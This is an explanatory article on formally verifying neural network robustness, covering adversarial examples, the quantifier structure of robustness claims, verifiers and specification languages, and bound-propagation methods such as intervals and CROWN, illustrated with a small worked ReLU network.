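# Formal verification of neural network robustness over all perturbations, and the extraction of response functions

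## Networks, perturbations and claims about every input

Formal verification of neural network robustness means mathematically proving or disproving that a trained network keeps a property under every change to its input within a stated set. The property is usually a classification. For example, a network that labels a photograph "dog" should still do so after any combination of small changes to the brightness of its pixels. The altered inputs form the perturbation set, and a robustness claim is the statement that the network has the property for every input in that set. Running the network on examples cannot establish such a claim, because the set is either infinite or far too large to list.

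Logicians have long treated claims about every member of a set as games in which one player defends the claim and the other looks for a counterexample. A defender who can always win has a rule for answering each of the opponent's moves, and a response function is that rule written as a function from moves to answers. In the simplest robustness claims, which researchers commonly use to benchmark verification programs, the defender has no choices to make. Some robustness claims do give the defender choices, and for those one can ask whether a response function can be extracted and whether it explains why the claim holds.

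### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input list holds the pixel values and the output list holds one score per class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the function layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the preceding layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. One of the most popular activation functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a small network from the survey, the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer, and the units output 1, 0 and 1. The last layer has no activation function, and the class with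 the highest score becomes the label.

Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a fixed formula that anyone who has them can write out. As long as no unit's sum changes sign, a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Its graph can bend only where some unit's sum crosses zero, so the function is piecewise linear.

Verification needs one number that tells a right answer from a wrong one, and the margin does this. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, and y for the correct class. Then

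m(x) = f_y(x) − (the highest f_i(x) among the other classes).

A positive margin means the network classifies x correctly. A margin of zero is a tie, which *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts as a failure.

### Adversarial examples

Much of the interest in claims about every nearby input goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network mislabel it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

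Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise, and their results suggest that random testing can miss adversarial examples. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of digits. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

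Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the large effect of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size a, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε·a·n, which grows with the number of pixels. This argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It computes the slope of the training loss with respect to each input value, then moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

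Attacks of this kind were also appearing in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent within a distance limit to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

The weakness persists after a decade of work on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard image classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

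### The basic claim, and the order of "for all" and "there exists"

Two symbols from logic make robustness claims exact. The symbol ∀ reads "for all" and ∃ reads "there exists". The basic claim concerns one nominal input x₀ and one distance ε:

∀x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then m(x) > 0.

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any coordinate, so the perturbation set is a box around x₀ in which each coordinate can change by up to ε, independently of the others. Researchers call the claim local robustness because it covers only inputs near x₀.

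A box in many dimensions can hold a vast number of inputs. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, each stored as one of 256 levels. A limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible settings per value, so the box can hold about 10^3780 different digital images. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the ∀ covers inputs that belong to no data set.

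Definitions of robustness differ slightly. *SoundnessBench* compares the network's output on every altered input with the true label, whereas *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares it with the label the network gives x₀. The two versions agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues also write a version that limits how far the output may move. Other claims combine ∀ with ∃.

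When both symbols occur in a sentence, their order matters. In the sentence "for every room in a hotel, there exists a key that opens it", the choice of key may depend on the room. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there exists a key that opens every room", which requires a master key. A hotel with a master key satisfies both sentences, but a hotel that only has a separate key for each room satisfies just the first.

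The basic claim has only a ∀ over inputs, so there is nothing to swap. Denying it does bring in ∃, however. To deny that all inputs in the box have a positive margin is to assert that at least one does not:

∃x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and m(x) ≤ 0.

A single such x, called a counterexample, refutes the claim. Checking it means confirming that x lies in the box and then running the network on it.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

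The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Both units work from the sum z = x₁ + x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(z − 1).

Let the score of the correct class be 1.25 + 2·h₂ and the score of the only other class be h₁. The margin is then

m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂.

The nominal input is (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the perturbation set is the square in which each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Across this square, z takes every value from −2 to 2. Since m depends on the inputs only through z, we can plot m against z alone. The graph bends at z = 0, where h₁ switches on, and at z = 1, where h₂ switches on.

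| Range of z | h₁ | h₂ | Margin m | Shape of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | flat |
| 0 to 1 | z | 0 | 1.25 − z | falls from 1.25 to 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 | z | z − 1 | z − 0.75 | rises from 0.25 to 1.25 |

The margin's lowest value is 0.25, at z = 1, which many inputs reach, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is positive, so the margin is positive on the entire square and the claim is true. The table proves the claim because its three ranges cover every possible z, and on each range the margin is a straight line, so its lowest value is at an end.

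If only the constant changes, from 1.25 to 0.75, the graph drops by 0.5 and its minimum becomes −0.25. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum is 1, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and m = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. This point lies inside the square, so it is a counterexample and the claim is false.

### What attacks can and cannot settle

The altered network also shows how an attack can miss counterexamples. The margin falls as z rises just above z = 0, so the fast gradient sign method raises both coordinates by the full ε and moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where z = 2 and the margin is back up at 0.75. This step skips the valley that contains the counterexamples. An attack that took small steps from (0.1, 0.1) would reach the valley, but the same attack from (−0.5, −0.5) would never move, because the gradient is zero there. Biggio and colleagues warned in 2013 that gradient descent can end in a flat region or a local minimum without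 evading the classifier.

Random testing would do better here, since the margin is zero or negative on one eighth of the square, but it is less reliable when the failing region is small. If the constant were 0.9999, the claim would fail only in a strip covering one twenty-thousandth of the square, and a thousand random tests would all pass about 95% of the time. Those results could not be distinguished from a thousand passes on the original network, for which the claim is true.

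Stronger attacks miss fewer counterexamples, but they can still miss some. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the perturbation set while resisting attack everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever it strays outside. They ran projected gradient descent from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps for each. 206 planted counterexamples survived every attack, some of them in networks with only ten inputs. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly. The experiment shows that a network can pass a very heavy attack and still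 violate its robustness claim, but because the team built these networks to hide failures, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary training leaves such points behind.

Attacks can therefore disprove robustness but not prove it. Researchers often summarise attack results as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no perturbation within ε changes the label. Nobody can search the whole box, so in practice they count an input as robust when their attacks fail on it. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this figure is an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. A measured 0% is exact, because it cannot go lower. Similarly, after Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, its error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a different attack might have made it misclassify more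 of the digits.

A single adversarial example can disprove some robustness claims but not others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts reported robust accuracy with a certified claim about one input. A reported robust accuracy of 90% already allows for failures, so one more adversarial example does not contradict it. But one counterexample within the stated distance disproves a certified claim, because the claim rules out any failure within that distance.

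### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a robustness claim. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a function that returns 1 when it has proved the claim, −1 when it has found a counterexample, and 0 when it has reached no conclusion. Many verifiers first run a quick attack to look for a counterexample, and start the slower search for a proof only if the attack fails.

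Any guaranteed lower bound above zero on the margin proves the claim, so the exact minimum is not needed. For the example network, showing that m ≥ 0.1 on the whole square would be enough, even though the true minimum is 0.25. A lower bound of −0.5 would leave the question open, because the minimum could lie on either side of zero.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false claim proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers 0 is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim of its kind, by proof or by counterexample. Methods that only compute lower bounds are usually incomplete. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that they can become complete inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Both terms describe the method rather than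 its implementation, so a bug can make a sound method give false answers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) add in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that most proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which scores tools on verifying these properties. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical task concerns a single digit image and a given ε. A correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and running out of time earned nothing. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply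 its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

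## Kinds of robustness claim and their quantifiers

The basic claim covers every input in a box around one nominal input x₀. Engineers also want guarantees about pairs of inputs, a change that an attacker chooses once and reuses, and errors in the network's weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes many of these claims as formulas and sorts them by their quantifier prefix, the order in which ∀ and ∃ appear. In the table, N(x) is the network's output on x, c(x) is the label and τ is a perturbation.

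| Claim | Prefix | Condition | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀x | if x is within ε of x₀, then c(x) = c(x₀) | one photograph with altered pixels |
| Global robustness | ∀x ∀x′ | if x and x′ are within ε, then c(x) = c(x′) | a particle classifier at CERN |
| Monotonicity | ∀x ∀x′ | if x′ is x with feature i raised, then N(x) ≤ N(x′) | a credit risk score |
| Non-interference | ∀x ∀x′ | if the public features agree, then N(x) = N(x′) | a score that must not reveal a private attribute |
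| Universal perturbation | ∃τ ∀x | τ is within ε of zero and c(x + τ) ≠ c(x) | one noise pattern that spoils any photograph |
| Backdoor trigger | ∃τ ∀x | c(x with patch τ) = j | a pixel patch planted through the training data |
| Robust nowhere | ∀x ∃τ | τ is within ε of zero and c(x + τ) ≠ c(x) | an argument that a fallback system is always needed |
| Recoverability | ∀d ∃u | correction u keeps the system safe after disturbance d | a car steering against a gust |
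| Fault tolerance | ∀θ ∀x | the output with weights θ is safe | radiation flipping bits in aircraft electronics |

Unlike a ∀ and an ∃, two ∀s in a row can change places without altering the claim.

### Claims about two inputs

Global robustness removes the fixed x₀ and compares every pair of nearby inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) verifies such claims using two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x′, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

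The search takes a lot of computation because it covers pairs of inputs from the whole input range. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that the previous best method handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. Their tool handled a network with 500 units and another with six layers of 50. Their test networks include a CERN classifier that sorts particles in real time and a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

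Monotonicity and non-interference also need two copies of the network. Monotonicity compares an input with a version in which one feature is higher. Regulators impose it on credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Non-interference compares inputs that have the same public features but different secret ones. Global fairness is similar but concerns labels. For example, a hiring model should give the same decision to two nearly identical applicants who differ in gender.

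The example network from the previous section, with margin m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂, shows that these claims are independent. It gives every input the same label, so it is globally robust for every ε. But its margin falls from 1.25 at (0, 0) to 0.25 at (1, 0), so the margin is not monotone in x₁. If x₂ were secret, the network would fail non-interference, because the margin is 0.25 at (1, 0) and 1.25 at (1, 1). It would still satisfy the fairness claim, because the label never changes.

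### Why plain global robustness fails

Any network that uses at least two labels on an unbroken range of inputs violates global robustness, however small ε is. If one moves from an input labelled "dog" to an input labelled "cat" in steps no longer than ε, the label must change between two consecutive inputs, and those two inputs are a counterexample. The claim also fails for digital images once ε allows one pixel to change by one brightness level, because a series of such changes can turn any image into any other.

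Athavale and colleagues repaired the definition in 2024 with a confidence threshold. The softmax function converts scores into shares that sum to 1, giving class i the share e^(f_i) divided by the sum of e^(f_j) over all classes. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest share. The repaired claim is

∀x ∀x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then c(x) = c(x′).

At a decision boundary the two leading classes tie, so neither can have more than half of the total confidence. If κ is above one half, the label can therefore change near a boundary without violating the claim, as long as the network is unsure there. The claim fails only if the network is confident about some input within ε of another input with a different label.

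The altered example network, with the constant 0.75, changes its label at z = 0.75 and z = 1.25, so it violates plain global robustness. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)), where m is the margin. If ε = 0.1, a perturbation can move z by at most 0.2. The margin never changes faster than z, so any input that can reach a boundary has |m| ≤ 0.2 and a confidence below 0.55. The repaired claim therefore holds with κ = 0.55.

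In 2026 Athavale and colleagues found that this definition can still reject networks that seem secure. They proposed a symmetric version that requires the labels to agree only when both confidences exceed κ. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.6, the same example network labels (0, 0) correctly with confidence 0.68 and (0.5, 0.5) incorrectly with confidence 0.56. This pair violates the 2024 claim, but the symmetric claim holds because the network's confidence in the wrong label never exceeds 0.57. The weaker guarantee makes sense where a person reviews every low-confidence decision.

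A threshold can also make the claim too easy to satisfy. Dividing all the scores by a large number leaves every label unchanged but makes the shares more equal, and a network that never exceeds κ satisfies both versions automatically. A certified threshold therefore means little unless we also know the proportion of ordinary inputs that exceed it. Adversarial examples can exceed the threshold too, because networks can be highly confident in their wrong answers, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

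*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) defines a relaxed form of local robustness that ignores counterexamples below a chosen confidence. In one example, a network labelled a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence, and a perturbation of at most 16/255 changed the label to "deer" with 24.13% confidence. Every counterexample for that photograph had confidence below 80%, so the relaxed claim held at that threshold although ordinary local robustness failed.

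Strong robustness requires both the label to stay the same and the confidence to stay high. For a photograph of a ship, the network's confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21% while the label remained "ship", which violates strong robustness but not ordinary robustness.

### Why exact non-interference is too strict

Non-interference requires outputs to be identical, so a credit model that gives an applicant's secret postcode a weight of 0.0001 already violates it. Wurm argues that a network will fail whenever the secret correlates with anything in its training data, typically by an amount too small to matter. The proposed replacement compares two populations, A₁ and A₂, such as inputs with and without a protected attribute:

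∀x in A₁ ∃x′ in A₂: N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ,

and the same with A₁ and A₂ exchanged. Each output from one group then has a close match in the other.

A specification can allow a tolerance without the added ∃, although Wurm presents the ∃ as something a meaningful specification requires. It can require that outputs differ by at most δ whenever the public features agree, which is a ∀∀ claim. This guarantee differs from Wurm's. Suppose a network has a public feature p between 0 and 1 and a secret s, either 0 or 1, and computes ReLU(p − s) + ReLU(s − p). Its output is p when s = 0 and 1 − p when s = 1. Both values of s produce every output from 0 to 1, so Wurm's claim holds even with δ = 0. Yet anyone who knows p can work out s from the output, unless p = 1/2. The ∀∀ version rules this network out for any δ below 1, and is the better choice when an observer may know the public features.

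### Claims that mix "for all" and "there exists"

A universal perturbation is a single τ that changes the network's label for every x. A network can be robust nowhere and still have no universal perturbation, because different inputs may need different τ. Suppose a classifier labels the numbers from −1 to 1 by their sign, and an attacker can shift a number by up to 1.5. The attacker can move any of these numbers across zero, so the classifier is robust nowhere. But no single shift changes every label, because any shift that makes −1 positive leaves 1 positive.

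An attack that reduces a network's accuracy to 0% on a test set proves that the network is not robust at any image in the set. It also suggests that the network is robust nowhere, but a single robust input outside the set would refute that.

A backdoor trigger overwrites a fixed region of the input, whereas a universal perturbation adds a small change to all of it. The trigger must also make the network give every input one chosen label j. The network's owner wants the claim that such a trigger exists to be false. Negating it reverses both quantifiers, so the owner wants every patch to have at least one input that does not receive label j. Under this definition, a patch that works on all but one image in a million is not a trigger. Universal perturbations found in practice also fool most inputs, not all. A useful security check therefore needs a success rate, and Wurm cites a procedure by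 Pham and Sun that certifies that no trigger of a given shape reaches a chosen success rate.

Whether a trigger exists can also depend on the values the patch may take. Wurm constructs a network that has no trigger when patch pixels can be only 0 or 1, but has one when they can also be ½, a value that activates neither a feature nor its opposite. A search that treats pixels as continuous can therefore report a backdoor that no permitted patch could activate.

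Recoverability has the prefix ∀∃, since the correction may depend on the disturbance. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, illustrates how such a claim relates to a network. A car drives along a road that extends 3 units to each side of its centre. The crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, and returns a change v in the sideways velocity.

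If the car keeps moving as before, its next reading will be about 2x − y. The sensor errors in this estimate add up to at most 0.75 and the wind can add 1, which leaves 1.25 of the 3 units. A correction v therefore keeps the car on the road if |v + 2x − y| < 1.25. The recoverability claim is that such a v exists for every pair of readings up to 3.25 from the centre. This is true because v = y − 2x makes the left side zero. Daggitt and colleagues verify the stronger claim that the network's own output always satisfies the inequality. Replacing v with N(x, y) removes the ∃ and leaves only ∀, with the network as the response function.

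### Faults in the weights

Fault tolerance treats the weights as uncertain. In the original example network, suppose the weight on h₁ changes from 1 to θ. At z = 1 the margin is 1.25 − θ, so a fault of up to 0.2 leaves it at 0.05 or more, but a fault of 0.3 can make it negative. Attackers and radiation can flip bits in stored weights, and analog chips have small errors in all their weights at once. Multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain activation makes the constraints nonlinear, so verifiers built for input perturbations cannot simply treat the weights as extra inputs.

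### What specification languages can state

Most verifiers read claims in a shared format called VNN-LIB. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its second version in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines that version's grammar and meaning. A file, called a query, declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs and outputs. These conditions describe a counterexample to the claim, and the verifier must decide whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the claim is true.

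Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies into one file. Version 2.0 lets them declare a second network "equal-to" the first, so they can state global robustness, monotonicity and non-interference. The declaration also allows a verifier to reuse what it has deduced about one copy for the other. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, and that the tools could read most of them.

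VNN-LIB 2.0 does not support alternating quantifiers. The conditions in a query contain no quantifiers, and the query is interpreted with a single ∃ over all the inputs. A query can therefore express the negation of a ∀∀ claim, which has the form ∃∃, but not the negation of a ∀∃ claim, which has the form ∃∀.

VNN-LIB has no exponential function, so it cannot express a condition on confidence directly. Afzal and colleagues replace "confidence below 80%" with a limit of about 1.39 on the leading class's advantage over the runner-up. Any input within that limit has a confidence below 80%, so the method never proves a false claim. With ten classes, however, an advantage of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only about 31%, so a verifier may report counterexamples that the intended claim allows. Afzal and colleagues build such conditions into extra layers at the end of the network so that existing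 verifiers can check them. They tested the method on 8,870 verification tasks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters.

Vehicle is a higher-level language in which users write "forall" and "exists" directly and describe inputs in ordinary units. Its compiler translates the car's safety condition into two queries, one for each side of the road. These queries are hard to recognise as conditions about a road, partly because the network takes positions rescaled to between 0 and 1. One query, for example, contains the condition 16a − 8b + v ≤ 2.75, where a and b are rescaled readings.

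A user can write a claim with alternating quantifiers in Vehicle but cannot verify it. The underlying verifier accepts only ∃, so the compiler reports an error showing where the alternation arose. The slides for *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, June 2026) still list detecting and explaining alternating quantifiers among the compiler's tasks.

### Distance and meaning

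Even a claim with the right quantifiers may use a perturbation set that does not match the changes people care about. Moving a white digit one pixel to the left does not change which digit it is, but it can change the pixels along its edges by almost the full brightness range, far outside a typical box. The box also contains noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications should ideally cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but this set usually has no precise definition. Researchers therefore use small regions around known examples instead.

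Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition use other perturbation sets. In one, the distribution-shift benchmark, a generative network produces altered versions of a digit and passes them to the classifier. The perturbation set is a box that bounds the generator's settings, and a small change in these settings can alter many pixels together. The guarantee covers only the alterations that the generator has learned to make.

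In the sentence benchmark, the network receives embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another program computes from sentences. A box in this space can hold the embeddings of several rewordings, but most of its points correspond to no sentence. A counterexample may therefore match no possible sentence, and an ordinary paraphrase may lie outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a simpler case of this problem, in which a yes-or-no answer encoded as 0 or 1 is replaced by the whole interval from 0 to 1 to save computation. The verifier must then also check impossible answers such as 0.97.

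Critics can fairly object that such claims certify the wrong thing. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) supports part of this objection, finding that many counterexamples reported by leading verifiers are false alarms caused by the robustness definition itself. Readers can also overestimate a network's robustness if they take a proof about small pixel changes as evidence of robustness to fog or a new camera angle.

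The main reply is that a small box is the right set for an attacker who can make only small changes, and that a network which fails on an invisible change has a real defect. On this view, passing the test is a minimum requirement, not proof of general reliability. Giving this reply means accepting much of the objection for vision and language. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply in those areas, because nobody has a clear definition of correct behaviour.

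The objection is weaker when the inputs are physical measurements. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the engineers who designed the system wrote its properties. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In the car example, Daggitt and colleagues combine the network's verified property with a proof about the car's motion, and conclude that the car never leaves the road if wind and sensor error stay within the model's limits.

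## Bounding the output over a whole set of inputs

A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin using a relaxation, a simpler set of outputs that includes every output the network can produce on the perturbation set and possibly some it cannot. If every output in the relaxation has a positive margin, the robustness claim is true. Otherwise, the claim could be true or false, because the network may be unable to produce the outputs whose margin is zero or less.

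The example network from the first section has the margin m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(z − 1), and z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. The margin's true minimum on the square is 0.25, so a tight enough relaxation should prove the claim.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of every term with a positive weight and the upper limit of every term with a negative one. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of the unit's output. In the example:

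- z lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
- z − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- m is therefore at least 1.25 − 2 + 2·0 = −0.75.

This bound is sound but too low to prove anything. It combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but no input produces both, because h₁ reaches 2 only at z = 2, where h₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not track how quantities that depend on the same input are related. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simpler example. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4.

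The error from interval bounds can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more careful bounds with intervals inside networks with 256 units per layer, the output bounds moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. Intervals are attractive because computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds preserve the connection to z. The graph of h₁ on the range from −2 to 2 never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

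h₁ ≤ (z + 2)/2.

The other unit, h₂, is never below 0 and never below z − 1. It is therefore never below any line between these two:

h₂ ≥ α(z − 1), for any α between 0 and 1.

The margin subtracts h₁, so a lower bound on m needs the upper line for h₁. It adds h₂, which needs the lower line. Substituting both gives

m ≥ 1.25 − (z + 2)/2 + 2α(z − 1) = 0.25 − 2α + (2α − 0.5)·z.

The right-hand side is a straight line in z, so its lowest value is at z = −2 or z = 2. That value is 2α − 0.75 when α is at most 1/4, and 1.25 − 6α when α is larger. The best choice is α = 1/4, where the z term vanishes and m ≥ −0.25. This improves on the interval bound by 0.5 but still does not prove the claim. A poor choice of α can give a worse bound than intervals do, such as −4.75 at α = 1.

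The same reasoning covers any ReLU unit whose sum s lies between known limits l and u:

- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly s.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, then αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Only the last case loses precision. Researchers call such units unstable, and both units in the example are unstable.

### From the margin back to the input

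Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended these bounds to deep networks with a method called CROWN, which works backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. CROWN replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, plus a constant, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain:

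m(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

The smallest value of the right-hand side on the box is its value at x₀ minus ε·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). CROWN adds all the terms in each input before taking this minimum, so contributions from different units can cancel, as the two z terms did at α = 1/4.

The lines require limits l and u for every unit. CROWN finds these limits by running the same backward pass for each unit, starting with the earliest layers. Its computing time is proportional to L²n³ for a network with L layers of n units each. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

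CROWN sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used α = u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues found that on large networks CROWN could certify distances 19% to 26% greater than Fast-Lin could. However, the tightest fit around a single unit does not guarantee the best bound on the margin. In the example, h₂ has l = −3 and u = 1, so CROWN chooses α = 0 and gets m ≥ −0.75, the same bound as intervals give. Fast-Lin chooses α = 1/4, which happens to be the best value.

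A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts every α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. In the example, the bound rises as α increases from 0 to 1/4 and then falls, so ascent with small enough steps approaches −0.25. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, optimises the limits of the hidden units together with the final bound.

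This optimisation takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that when the tool also splits the problem into cases, the stored α values take up more graphics memory than the weights. Spreading the weights over two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds bit-for-bit identical, but it does not reduce the memory taken up by the α values.

### Tighter relaxations and their cost

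Fast-Lin bounds each unit's output between two parallel lines. The output is then a multiple of the unit's input sum, plus a bounded error, and the set of possible outputs is a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides. CROWN does not require the lines to be parallel.

The triangle relaxation uses both extreme lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s, together with the upper line, to enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU. A linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, then finds the lowest margin that the constraints allow. In the example this is −0.25, the same bound that adjusting α gave, and it occurs at z = 1, h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0. In the real network h₁ is 1 at that point, and the excess of 0.5 accounts for the whole gap between −0.25 and the true minimum.

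Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that connect several units. One such constraint for the example is

h₁ ≤ (z + 2 + 2·h₂)/3,

which holds for every z from −2 to 2. At z = 1 and h₂ = 0 it limits h₁ to 1, which removes the false point. Together with h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ z − 1, it gives m ≥ 0.25 and proves the claim. The constraint comes from the convex hull of the values that z, h₁ and h₂ can take together, a solid with corners at (−2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). One of its faces is the constraint. Computing such a hull is easy for two units but quickly becomes expensive for larger groups, so practical methods limit the size of each group.

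*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the description of a single unit by using its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. One example is the function max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the fact that x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so it allows a maximum of 1.5 at (1, 1). Because both inputs are at most 1, the unit's output is at most 1 − x₂. Adding this constraint lowers the upper bound to 1, which is exact.

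Semidefinite relaxations describe a ReLU with input s and output h by three constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h·(h − s) = 0. They treat each product of two values as a new unknown and require the matrix of these unknowns to be positive semidefinite, a condition that any matrix of actual products meets. This retains some of the dependence between units. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods as tighter but less efficient.

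| Relaxation | Main cost | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two passes through the network | −0.75 |
| Linear, with CROWN's choice of α | a backward pass for every unit | −0.75 |
| Linear, with optimised α | many repeated backward passes | −0.25 |
| Triangle | linear programs | −0.25 |
| Joint constraints on both units | the convex hull of each group | 0.25 (exact) |

### Smooth activations and attention

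Linear bounds also work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whose graphs are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If a unit's sum is always positive, any tangent lies above the graph and the line joining the graph's two ends lies below it. If the sum is always negative, the tangent lies below the graph and the joining line lies above it. If the sum can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches it to the right of zero, and the lower line starts at the right end and touches it to the left of zero. If the touching point for either line would fall outside the sum's range, the line joining the ends replaces that line.

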